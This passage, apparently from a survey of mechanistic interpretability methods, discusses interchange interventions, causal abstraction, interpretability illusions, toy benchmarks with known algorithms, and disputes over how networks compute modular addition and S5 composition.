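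SAEs are designed to give short descriptions of activations, and VPD is designed to give short descriptions of the weights in use on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that neither is a short description of the computation, which is what people want to understand. They call their measure a proxy and say that the field has no principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

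The shortest description of a network's activations can conflict with the shortest description of its computation, as the days of the week show. Naming a day with seven latents takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, while giving its position on a circle by two coordinates at 5 bits each takes 10 bits, so seven latents describe the activations more briefly. But if the network adds days by rotating around the circle, a single rule describes every sum, while separate latents need a table of 49 entries.

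## What interventions can and cannot settle

Researchers can use an intervention to test whether a network adds days of the week by rotating around a circle. A short description of the network's activations can't settle this, because the question is about its computation. In the test, they turn the activation by a seventh of a circle and check whether the network's answer moves forward by one day. If it doesn't, the network doesn't add days this way, even if a circle summarises its activations well. If the answer does move forward by one day, the result supports the rotation explanation, but other explanations might predict the same result.

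### Swapping in values from another input

The theory behind such tests, causal abstraction, compares a network with an algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and a map assigns each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm explains the network if changing a variable and changing the matching part always have the same effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) takes the general definition from Beckers and Halpern and its adaptation to neural networks from Geiger and colleagues.

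The usual change is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, copies one part's value from the source run into the base run, and lets that run finish. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the outputs match.

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. It has one hidden layer with two neurons, which have no ReLU, to keep the arithmetic short:

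h₁ = (x + y) + 2z

h₂ = 2(x + y) − z

The output is (3h₁ + h₂)/5, which equals *x* + *y* + *z*. The proposed algorithm first computes *s* = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. Let the base be (1, 2, 4) and the source (5, 3, 1). In the source, *s* is 8, so after the swap the algorithm gives 8 + 4 = 12. The network gives 12 only if we swap the right part:

| Part swapped | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
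| none | (11, 2) | 7 |
| neuron 1 | (10, 2) | 6.4 |
| neuron 2 | (11, 15) | 9.6 |
| the direction for *s* | (16, 12) | 12 |

For the last row, we convert the hidden layer to new axes, *s* = (h₁ + 2h₂)/5 and *z* = (2h₁ − h₂)/5, set *s* to 8, and convert back. This swap gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. So the test refutes the claim that either neuron alone holds *s* and supports the claim that a particular direction does.

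In a real network, nobody knows the direction in advance. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for it. DAS trains an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The researcher decides beforehand how many dimensions to assign to each variable. If the IIA is high on new pairs of inputs, researchers usually conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

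A different algorithm for the same task first computes *t* = *y* + *z* and then adds *x*. The source has *t* = 4, so the swap should give 1 + 4 = 5. No map from the hidden layer to *t* can give the required result for every input. The inputs (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4) produce the same hidden state, (11, 2), so any given swap has the same result for both, but the algorithm requires 5 for the first and 6 for the second. This refutation doesn't depend on how well anyone searches for the part.

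### Small networks with thousands of explanations

Many explanations may pass a test even if it can refute others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many pass, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

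XOR suits this purpose because there are several ways to build it from simpler logic gates. One is "A or B, but not both", which needs the intermediate values "A or B" and "A and B". Another is "A without B, or B without A". An explanation has to specify which intermediate values the network computes and where. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways.

In the first, they started from circuits. They listed the network's subnetworks, deleted everything outside each one, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its neurons with logic gates so that every neuron's activations were consistent with its label and with the labels of the neurons feeding into it. The average circuit had 535.8 such labellings, for a total of 45,543.

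In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms for XOR, tried every assignment of the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons, and measured the IIA of each. After leaving out assignments contained in a larger one, they found 159 with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

The 159 assignments are more troubling than the 45,543 labellings. The labellings only had to be consistent with the activations, without surviving any swaps. The test for circuits also deletes everything outside the circuit at once, a weakness that adversarial ablation of weights is meant to remedy. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a neuron that does very little. But the assignments passed the interchange test perfectly, and they include two different algorithms, so they can't all be minor variants of one explanation.

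As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one.

The number fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, though the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. This offers some hope for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' outputs. They acknowledge that language models may differ from toy networks, but say that anyone who expects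 the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

All of these explanations use single neurons or groups of neurons as parts. Even with that restriction, the explanation was not unique, because the test did not determine which neurons to use or which of their activations count as "true". Allowing other kinds of parts, such as directions in rotated activations or features from a learned dictionary, can only add candidates.

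### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function, linear or not. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves it:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
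- From every layer, any output is reachable by some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The addition network with two neurons violates the second assumption, since (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4) have the same hidden state. We can satisfy the assumption by adding a third neuron that copies *x* but has no connection to the output. The network still computes the same function, but every input now has its own hidden state.

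Suppose the algorithm is an absurd one that first computes the product *p* = *xy*, then outputs *p* − *xy* + *x* + *y* + *z*, recomputing *xy* from the inputs. Without a swap, the products cancel and the sum is right. If we swap in *p* = 15 from the source (5, 3, 1), the algorithm gives 15 − 2 + 7 = 20 for the base (1, 2, 4). No part of the network computes a product, but we can still construct a map that passes the test.

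The map first gives every hidden state that occurs its own code number in each new coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the input. We can then read *p* from the first coordinate by looking up the input and multiplying. A swap puts the source's code into the first coordinate and leaves the base's codes in the others. This mixture never occurs naturally, so when we convert back, we can assign it any hidden state for which the network outputs 20, such as one with h₁ = 30 and h₂ = 10. We can do the same for every other mixture. The set of mixtures is countable and the set of suitable hidden states is uncountable, so there are always enough to give each mixture a different one.

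The map does all the computation specific to the algorithm. The network only keeps different inputs distinct and turns the final state into an output. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore no evidence of how the network adds, and the same construction would work for any other algorithm.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely maps different inputs to different internal states. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it mostly holds in practice.

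### Learned maps and random networks

A map that exists may still be impossible to learn, and the map in the proof is an enormous lookup table. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The first can only select neurons, the second applies an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS, and the third uses a reversible neural network, so it can be nonlinear.

In their first task, a network receives four short vectors and must decide whether the first two are equal to each other if and only if the last two are. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. With linear maps, the IIA for this algorithm was clearly lower in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers. An earlier study by Geiger and colleagues had found the same pattern, which looks like evidence about where the network stores the two results. With nonlinear maps, the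 IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA above 80 per cent on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

The second task uses Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Among the models tested, those with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, while those with 160 and 410 million did. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with random versions of all four. For the largest model, an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

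The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A model that can't name the right person doesn't implement an algorithm for naming them, so the map must have supplied the missing computation.

In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random version of the 410-million-parameter model. On the trained version, the nonlinear map still achieved a perfect IIA and the linear map did reasonably well. At least in this case, then, how well a map generalises to new kinds of input distinguishes a trained model from a random one.

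It's less clear that generalisation can separate two algorithms in a model that solves the task. To test this, Sutter and colleagues used a logical formula that can be computed in two ways:

(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C)

They trained one network so that particular neurons in its second layer held the intermediate values of the first version of the algorithm. With linear maps, that version had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 1, and the second version had about 0.75. In a network trained on the second version, the first version scored about 0.65 with linear maps. With nonlinear maps, the two versions scored almost equally in each network, even though these scores came from inputs the maps had not been trained on.

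Nonlinear maps do not always reach a high IIA. For an algorithm that begins by copying the first vector in the equality task, the IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on 1,000 samples, it reached over 99 per cent on those samples. With 1.28 million samples, it did not get above 55 per cent, because the lookup table it had to learn was too big. A low IIA therefore doesn't by itself refute the algorithm, since the map may have been too small or badly trained.

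### What a linear map assumes

Restricting maps to linear ones blocks the construction in the proof and gave the right answer for the logical formula. But it amounts to assuming that the network stores each variable in its own linear subspace and uses the same subspace on every input. A circle of weekdays fits this assumption, since the circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. The assumption excludes a variable stored in different directions in different contexts, or one that depends on which region of a polytope the activation falls in.

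In the experiment with the logical formula, the assumption was true because Sutter and colleagues had trained the networks to keep each variable in its own neurons. For ordinary language models, the evidence is more indirect. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, which we would expect if these maps mostly picked up what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them lean towards linear representations, but they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task themselves.

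"Linear" is not a single restriction either. Take the addition network with its third, disconnected neuron, and return to the algorithm that first computes *t* = *y* + *z*. With two neurons, every map failed. Now that the layer also holds *x*, the variable *t* is a linear function of the activations:

t = (3h₁ + h₂)/5 − h₃

We can convert the hidden layer to the coordinates *t*, *x* and *z*, set *t* to the source's value of 4, and convert back. The base state (11, 2, 1) becomes (9, −2, 1), and the output is (27 − 2)/5 = 5, as the algorithm requires. The same swap works for every pair of inputs. So the algorithm passes the test perfectly after we add a neuron that has no effect on the output, even though no map could align it with the smaller network.

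If we allow only orthogonal matrices, the algorithm fails again. A swap along the direction used to read *t* moves the output only two-sevenths of the required distance, from 7 to 6.43, and no other choice of perpendicular axes works for all inputs. But a residual stream without normalisation has no fixed right angles, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, so stretching its axes could change which algorithms pass without changing what the network computes. This weakens the case for preferring orthogonal maps.

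Sutter and colleagues compare the choice of map to an older debate about probes. A complex enough probe can learn to compute a property that the network never uses, while a simple one can miss a property that the network does use. Researchers proposed limiting a probe's capacity, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring its description length, but did not settle the debate. The same trade-off applies to maps. Anyone who penalises a map's complexity has to choose how to measure it, and the answer depends on that choice, just as description length depends on the choice of code.

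### Waking a dormant pathway

Even an orthogonal map can find a part that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) with a network of three hidden neurons whose output should equal its input *x*. Neuron 1 holds *x* but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 is connected to the output but is always 0. Neuron 3 holds *x* and alone passes it to the output.

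The direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 is (0.71, 0.71, 0). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their difference is (4, 0, 4), and its component along this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding that component to the base state gives (3, 2, 1). If the neurons' output weights are 0, 2 and 1, the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced only neuron 3's value with its value from the source.

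The swap works because neuron 1 supplies the information about *x* and neuron 2 supplies the route to the output. Neuron 2 carries nothing in normal operation, so the swap activates a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use. The direction still has a perfect IIA, and so does neuron 3, which is at right angles to it. IIA alone therefore gives no reason to choose neuron 3 over the direction.

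Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to remove the component of the direction that can't affect the output and repeat the swap. In the example, this leaves only neuron 2, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. If most of the effect had remained, it would have been evidence against an illusion. The second check is to compare how much the activations vary along the two components, since a dormant component should vary much less.

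They also found such a direction in an MLP layer of a language model, using the task with two names. Swapping along it reduced the difference between the model's scores for the two names by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the layer's entire activation increased the difference by 8 per cent (figures cited in *Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). Similarly, replacing both neuron 1 and neuron 2 in the toy network with their values from the source leaves the output unchanged.

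*Whose Effect Is It?* points out that even the direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine has a larger effect than swapping the whole state at the same place, so a part can't be rejected just because its effect exceeds that of the whole layer. Checking for unusually large changes to the activation doesn't help either, because a swap along one direction can never move the activation further than the distance between the two runs. In the toy network, the swap moves the activation by 2.83, while the runs are 5.66 apart.

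Wu and colleagues, who include Geiger, published a reply. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argues that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on one's definition of causality. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu's group also argues that explanations found with DAS still let researchers predict and control the model, whatever pathway the intervention uses.

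That is a fair defence of DAS as a tool for control. Someone who wants to change a model's answer reliably may not care whether the pathway was dormant, as long as the change also works on new inputs. But it doesn't help us determine which parts a network uses. In the toy network, we could delete neurons 1 and 2 without changing any output, so it would be wrong to explain the network's computation by saying that it stores *x* in those neurons.

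### What a claim needs in order to generalise

Such disagreements are easier to settle if people say exactly what they are claiming. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every claim about a network's internals should specify three things: the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question; the class of interventions that the claim covers; and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish.

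We can sort estimands by the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation. Suppose we are studying why a model refuses some requests. On the lowest rung, we ask whether certain activations correlate with refusal. On the middle rung, we ask whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. On the top rung, we take one prompt on which the model complied and ask whether it would have refused if the activations had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one.

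A common mistake, according to Joshi and colleagues, is to show that replacing the activations of some set of units S changes a behaviour, and then to call S "the mechanism" for it. The experiment shows that, averaged over inputs,

p(y | do(h_S := h′), x) ≠ p(y | x)

where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations of S to h′. This makes S sufficient to influence the output. It doesn't show that S is necessary, since the model might produce the same output without it, or that S is unique, since other sets of units might have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the top rung because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input.

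Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims, such as the claim that a network would have answered a particular prompt differently without part S, as largely unverifiable without additional supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a network that always gives the same output for the same input, because we can rerun it on the same prompt with S removed. It is harder to specify what "removed" means, since setting S's activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt can give different results. Joshi and colleagues also say that a claim of necessity needs a model that specifies what stays fixed.

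A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. It inferred the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

In their view, evidence that a claim generalises has to rule out other explanations that make the same predictions on the tested inputs but different ones elsewhere. Suppose a direction seems to represent sentiment, but every positive text in the data is about holidays and every negative one is about illness. The direction could represent sentiment, topic or a mixture, and more data of the same kind won't show which. Texts in which sentiment changes but topic doesn't would distinguish these possibilities. The experiment with new names worked the same way, because the lookup table and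 the real mechanism gave the same results on familiar names but different results on unfamiliar ones.

The purpose determines how small the equivalence class has to be. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs the representation only up to an invertible linear map, which preserves the boundary between classes. Steering a model may require finding the right subspace but not particular axes within it. Editing a single piece of knowledge may require finding the individual elements. A canonical decomposition would have to meet the strictest of these standards, so evidence that steering works is too weak to establish one.

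### Choosing a mediator

In causal analysis, a mediator is whatever a cause acts through to produce its effect. When a prompt affects a model's answer, the mediator could be a neuron, an attention head, a direction or a larger subspace. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues organise the history of the field by the type of mediator researchers used, and note that researchers studying mechanisms often don't define their basic causal units. They argue that different mediators suit different goals, and call for standardised evaluations to compare the types fairly.

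They also recommend looking for new mediators that capture more sophisticated abstractions than the mostly linear ones in current use. A richer class of mediators may include the parts a network really uses, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem, published a year later, shows that it also makes it easier for parts the network doesn't use to pass an interchange test. A new type of mediator therefore needs its own restriction. For example, the hypothesis that a network adds days by rotating a circle in a plane is nonlinear in a specific way and makes predictions that could fail, unlike the hypothesis that it uses some invertible function of the activations, which predicts almost nothing.

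A standardised evaluation would also have to test for more than a high IIA. Swaps on unfamiliar inputs would catch maps that have memorised their training data, and the checks for dormant pathways would catch some directions that the network doesn't use. Under nonlinear maps, these tests would have distinguished the two versions of the logical formula only if the inputs happened to expose a difference. Researchers can face a similar problem even with a network trained on a precisely defined task, as in the disputes over networks that compute group operations.

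Interventions are better at ruling out proposed decompositions than at choosing among the ones that survive. One wrong output after a swap is enough to refute the claim that a given neuron holds *x* + *y*, if the claim is meant to be exact. To refute every proposal that uses the same algorithm, we would need to show that no permitted map between the network and the algorithm works, which is possible when the layer has lost the necessary information but is otherwise difficult. If several proposals survive, more swaps of the same kind may never distinguish them. Choosing one then also requires a restriction on which parts are allowed, and that restriction has to be justified on other grounds.

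## Networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers who already know how a network works can compare a decomposition with the right answer instead of looking for other reasons to prefer it. One way to get such a network is to build in the answer, either by writing the weights or by choosing a task so simple that the parts are hard to mistake. The other is to train a network on a well-understood task and then work out its algorithm. An algorithm worked out this way is an interpretation, so it can be wrong.

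### Scores on planted mechanisms

Tracr (2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so a proposed decomposition can be checked against the program. InterpBench (2024) trains networks so that chosen parts hold the variables of a known program. Because these weights are trained rather than compiled, they should be more like those of ordinary networks. Toy models of superposition are not built from a known program, but their task leaves little doubt about which features the network has to represent.

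Braun et al. tested APD, and Bushnaq et al. tested SPD, both methods for dividing weights, on a toy model that compresses its features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each column of W is the direction for one feature. When only that feature is present, the other columns hardly matter, so both teams counted each column as a planted mechanism. For each column, they found the closest match in any component. They reported the average cosine similarity and the average ratio of lengths, both of which should be 1.

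| Toy model | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra identity matrix | fails | fails | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra identity matrix | fails | fails | 1.000 | 1.031 |

These scores are excellent, and they rule out some older methods. Singular value decomposition, for instance, can split a matrix with two rows into at most two pieces, so it could never find five. But leaving W undivided as a single component would also give exactly 1 on both scores, because every column would match itself. An SPD subcomponent can't match every column this way, because all columns of a rank-one matrix lie on one line. For APD, we also need the plots of the components, which show one column in each for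 the model with five features.

The ground truth also isn't independent of the methods. Braun and colleagues call the columns "reasonable candidates" for it because they add up to W, few of them matter on any given input, and each is very simple. APD optimises for these same three properties. A high score therefore shows that training reached its target, but gives no separate reason to think that the target defines the right parts.

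In a harder toy model, 50 neurons have to compute 100 functions of the form *x* + ReLU(*x*). Both methods found one component per function in the weights that feed the neurons, though some of APD's components also carried part of a second function. In the weights that lead out of the neurons, APD found about 100 components and SPD found one. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure what the mechanisms in these weights were, so they had no known answer to check the two results against. They preferred SPD's result partly because it reconstructed the computation more cleanly, but SPD also split these weights into roughly one component per feature when they set its importance penalty too high.

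SAE scores depend heavily on which features the experimenters plant and which settings they choose. In the toy models of absorption and of wrong sparsity, SAEs recovered every feature under some conditions but failed when one feature implied another or when too few latents were active.

Even with compiled weights, the designer's program may not be the only correct description. Take two inputs A and B, each 0 or 1, and two neurons:

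h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

The output h₁ − 2h₂ is XOR. One programmer might choose these weights to count the true inputs and then subtract twice the value of "A and B", so that neuron 1 holds the count. Another might choose them to compute "A or B" and then subtract "A and B". In the second program, "A and B" is h₂ and "A or B" is h₁ − h₂. Both programs describe the weights exactly, and both pass every interchange test on their own variables. If the first program were the answer key, a method that returned the direction for "A or B" would lose points even though its answer is correct.

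### Clock and pizza

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, is one of the best-studied tasks for working out which algorithm a trained network uses. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer placed the numbers on circles and added their angles using trigonometric identities. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clock algorithm and reports a different one, the pizza algorithm, in similar networks trained on the same task.

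On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Put each number *n* on a circle of radius 1 at an angle of 30*n* degrees, so that 8 is at (−0.50, −0.87) and 6 is at (−1, 0). The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates:

x = xₐx_b − yₐy_b = 0.50

y = xₐy_b + yₐx_b = 0.87

This is the point at 60 degrees, which represents the number 2. Attention can do the multiplication, because it multiplies values from one token by weights that depend on another.

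The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two points, m = (−0.75, −0.43), which lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies in exactly the opposite direction. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. One way to do this uses absolute values:

(|mₓ| − |m_y|, (|mₓ + m_y| − |mₓ − m_y|)/√2) = (0.32, 0.61)

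This point is at about 63 degrees, closest to the number 2. A network with ReLU can compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The algorithm is weak on pairs of opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre. On the 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers.

Zhong and colleagues used numbers from 0 to 58. Their Model A was a one-layer transformer with its attention fixed to be uniform, and their Model B had ordinary attention. Both placed the numbers on circles, so the embeddings alone could not show which algorithm a network used. Several other measurements could:

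- In the pizza algorithm, the inputs matter only through their midpoint, so a small change to either embedding should affect the scores in the same way. The average cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in Model A and 0.33 in Model B.
- The pizza algorithm should be less confident about numbers that are far apart on the circle. The correct answer's score depended strongly on this distance in Model A but not in Model B.
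- When they kept only one circle in Model A's embeddings, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

Someone who had tested only the clock formula might well have accepted it on the basis of the 75 per cent figure. Model A also relies on more than one pizza. With one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. The circles have different spacings, so numbers nearly opposite on one are closer together on another.

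Zhong and colleagues could also change which algorithm a network learned by varying the mix of uniform and ordinary attention. Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm when the share of ordinary attention was low and the clock algorithm when it was high, though some runs seemed to fall in between. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones, had embeddings circular enough for this analysis. The others also solved the task, sometimes by placing the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left most of those algorithms for future work, so a network's algorithm can be unknown even when its task is perfectly defined.

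Even the label "pizza" leaves much of the computation unspecified. Zhong and colleagues define the algorithm by the pattern in its scores, partly because they proved that, as the two input numbers move apart, any symmetric linear combination of their circular embeddings shrinks in the same way. The circuits they found in trained networks were more complicated than the formula with absolute values.

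*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several suitable numbers. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, a neuron that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Groups of neurons with other spacings then narrow down the answer. When the inputs are reordered, the pizza neurons look almost the same as simpler ones. Zhong and colleagues' measurements still distinguish the two kinds of network, so whether a decomposition that treats them alike counts as fully correct depends on how detailed a description of the algorithm it is judged against.

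### Representations or cosets

Modular addition is a simple case of a group operation. A harder one is combining two shuffles of five items into the single shuffle that has the same effect. The 120 possible shuffles form the group S₅. Three teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, on this task and disagreed about how the network works.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained these networks using representations. A representation assigns every shuffle a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. It scores each candidate by the trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. In one four-dimensional representation,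 the trace is the number of items left in place, minus 1. It is largest for the right candidate, because combining two shuffles and then undoing the right answer leaves all five items in place.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, explained the same networks using cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that send item 1 to place 5. Suppose the first shuffle sends item 1 to place *j*, and the second sends whatever is in place *k* to place 5. Item 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when *j* = *k*. A neuron can detect whether this holds by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places, adding the value of *k* and subtracting the value of *j*. The result is zero only if *j* = *k*. If it is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the scores of all candidate answers that put item 1 in place 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the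 negative results. There are 25 combinations of an item and a place, and ruling out the wrong ones identifies the answer.

Stander and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that Chughtai and colleagues had. The network's scores correlated with the trace, the embeddings looked like a table of matrices, the hidden neurons seemed to compute the matrix product, and ablations showed that the proposed circuit accounted for most of the network's performance. Stander and colleagues could not find the table or the product, except for the one-dimensional sign representation, which only records whether a shuffle is odd or even.

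Both accounts predict the correlation with the trace, so it could not distinguish them. In this example, the number of cosets that a candidate shares with the right answer is the number of items that both shuffles send to the same place, which equals the trace plus 1.

Stander and colleagues had strong observational evidence of their own. In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on shuffles of six items, more than 99 per cent of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most had almost constant values within each coset. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. They then tested the account with interventions:

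| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 99.99% |
| swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% |
| reverse the signs of one input's embeddings | 0% |
| reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

In the last result, the loss also fell, even though the network hadn't been trained with absolute values. The coset account predicts this because an absolute value combines a neuron with its sign-reversed counterpart. Stander and colleagues point out that the account based on representations doesn't predict it.

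But the interventions had not ruled out a third account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on a network where the coset explanation could not hold and got results in the same direction. (This is not the Wu who defended DAS.) They conclude that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

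Wu and colleagues combine the two earlier accounts. The four-dimensional representation acts on the lists of five numbers that add up to zero, such as the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, by reordering them. A neuron that reads the value of place *k* is therefore reading one entry of the reordered list. The representation describes the reordering, and the coset describes which entry the neuron reads. They prove that an embedding weight function fits both earlier descriptions if and only if it has this form.

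They also found how the neurons fit together, which neither earlier account had specified. All neurons in a circuit use the same list, and each of the 25 combinations has one neuron, or a group of neurons acting as one. This also explains the interventions. Reversing the signs of both embeddings replaces the list with its negative, which works equally well, and taking the absolute value adds the two versions together.

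Wu and colleagues' account also explains an earlier finding by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another. According to the account, a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one.

To test the explanation more strictly, Wu and colleagues turned it into compact proofs of accuracy, which have to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. For 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, and on average it took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for trying every input. Proofs based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. The coset account could still be true because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a better proof might have used it more efficiently.

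Their account does not fit all the networks, either. For about half, the proof gave no guarantee, and inspection often showed that this was because the neurons did not share one list or some combinations were missing. Yet every network they examined fitted both earlier descriptions, so someone who had stopped at either one would have counted all 100 networks as explained.

The dispute also changes which parts a decomposition method should find. Stander and colleagues found circuits for one subgroup that behaved identically but used different representations in different training runs. These circuits would count as different mechanisms if the correct answer were defined by representations, but as the same mechanism if it were defined by cosets.

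### A transcoder that memorises

In the disputes over groups, researchers had to work out what the network computed. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, chose the computation himself, so that he could check whether a transcoder learns the same one. The layer replaces every input with its absolute value, using two neurons for each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In any sample, most inputs are zero and the rest are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The transcoder is trained to produce accurate outputs with few active latents. On these data, it learned almost exactly the two latents per input that match the layer's neurons.

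Olah then made one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5 per cent of the samples. The transcoder learned a latent that activates on p and writes p, and it rotated the latents for the first three inputs so that they stayed off on p. As a result, p activates one latent instead of three. The output is still right, but the original layer does not treat p specially, so the transcoder has memorised a data point that the original network did not.

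A small change to the input shows the difference. Suppose the memorising latent is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds its value to the first three outputs. On p, its value is 1, and the outputs are correctly (1, 1, 1). If x₁ drops to 0.9 and no other latent switches on, all three outputs drop to 0.9, while the original layer gives (0.9, 1, 1). Testing only on the training data could miss this.

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. A matrix called the Jacobian records the effect of each input on each output, and training can penalise the difference between the two Jacobians:

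‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating the full matrices would take too much compute for a real model, but one can estimate the penalty efficiently by comparing their effects on random vectors. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the first three inputs remained slightly rotated.

Olah presents all this as preliminary and gives two reasons for caution. A transcoder might match the Jacobian by adding latents with large weights that are barely active. In a network with superposition, a perfect match may also be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, the Jacobian contains one large effect for the feature and nine small ones that a good description should leave out. Anyone using the remedy therefore has to decide which differences to ignore.

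Real models probably memorise some of their training data, so a memorising latent isn't always a mistake. We can call it a mistake here only because we know what the layer does. In a language model, the same latent could reflect memorisation by the model or be a product of the transcoder's training, and its description would look equally convincing either way.

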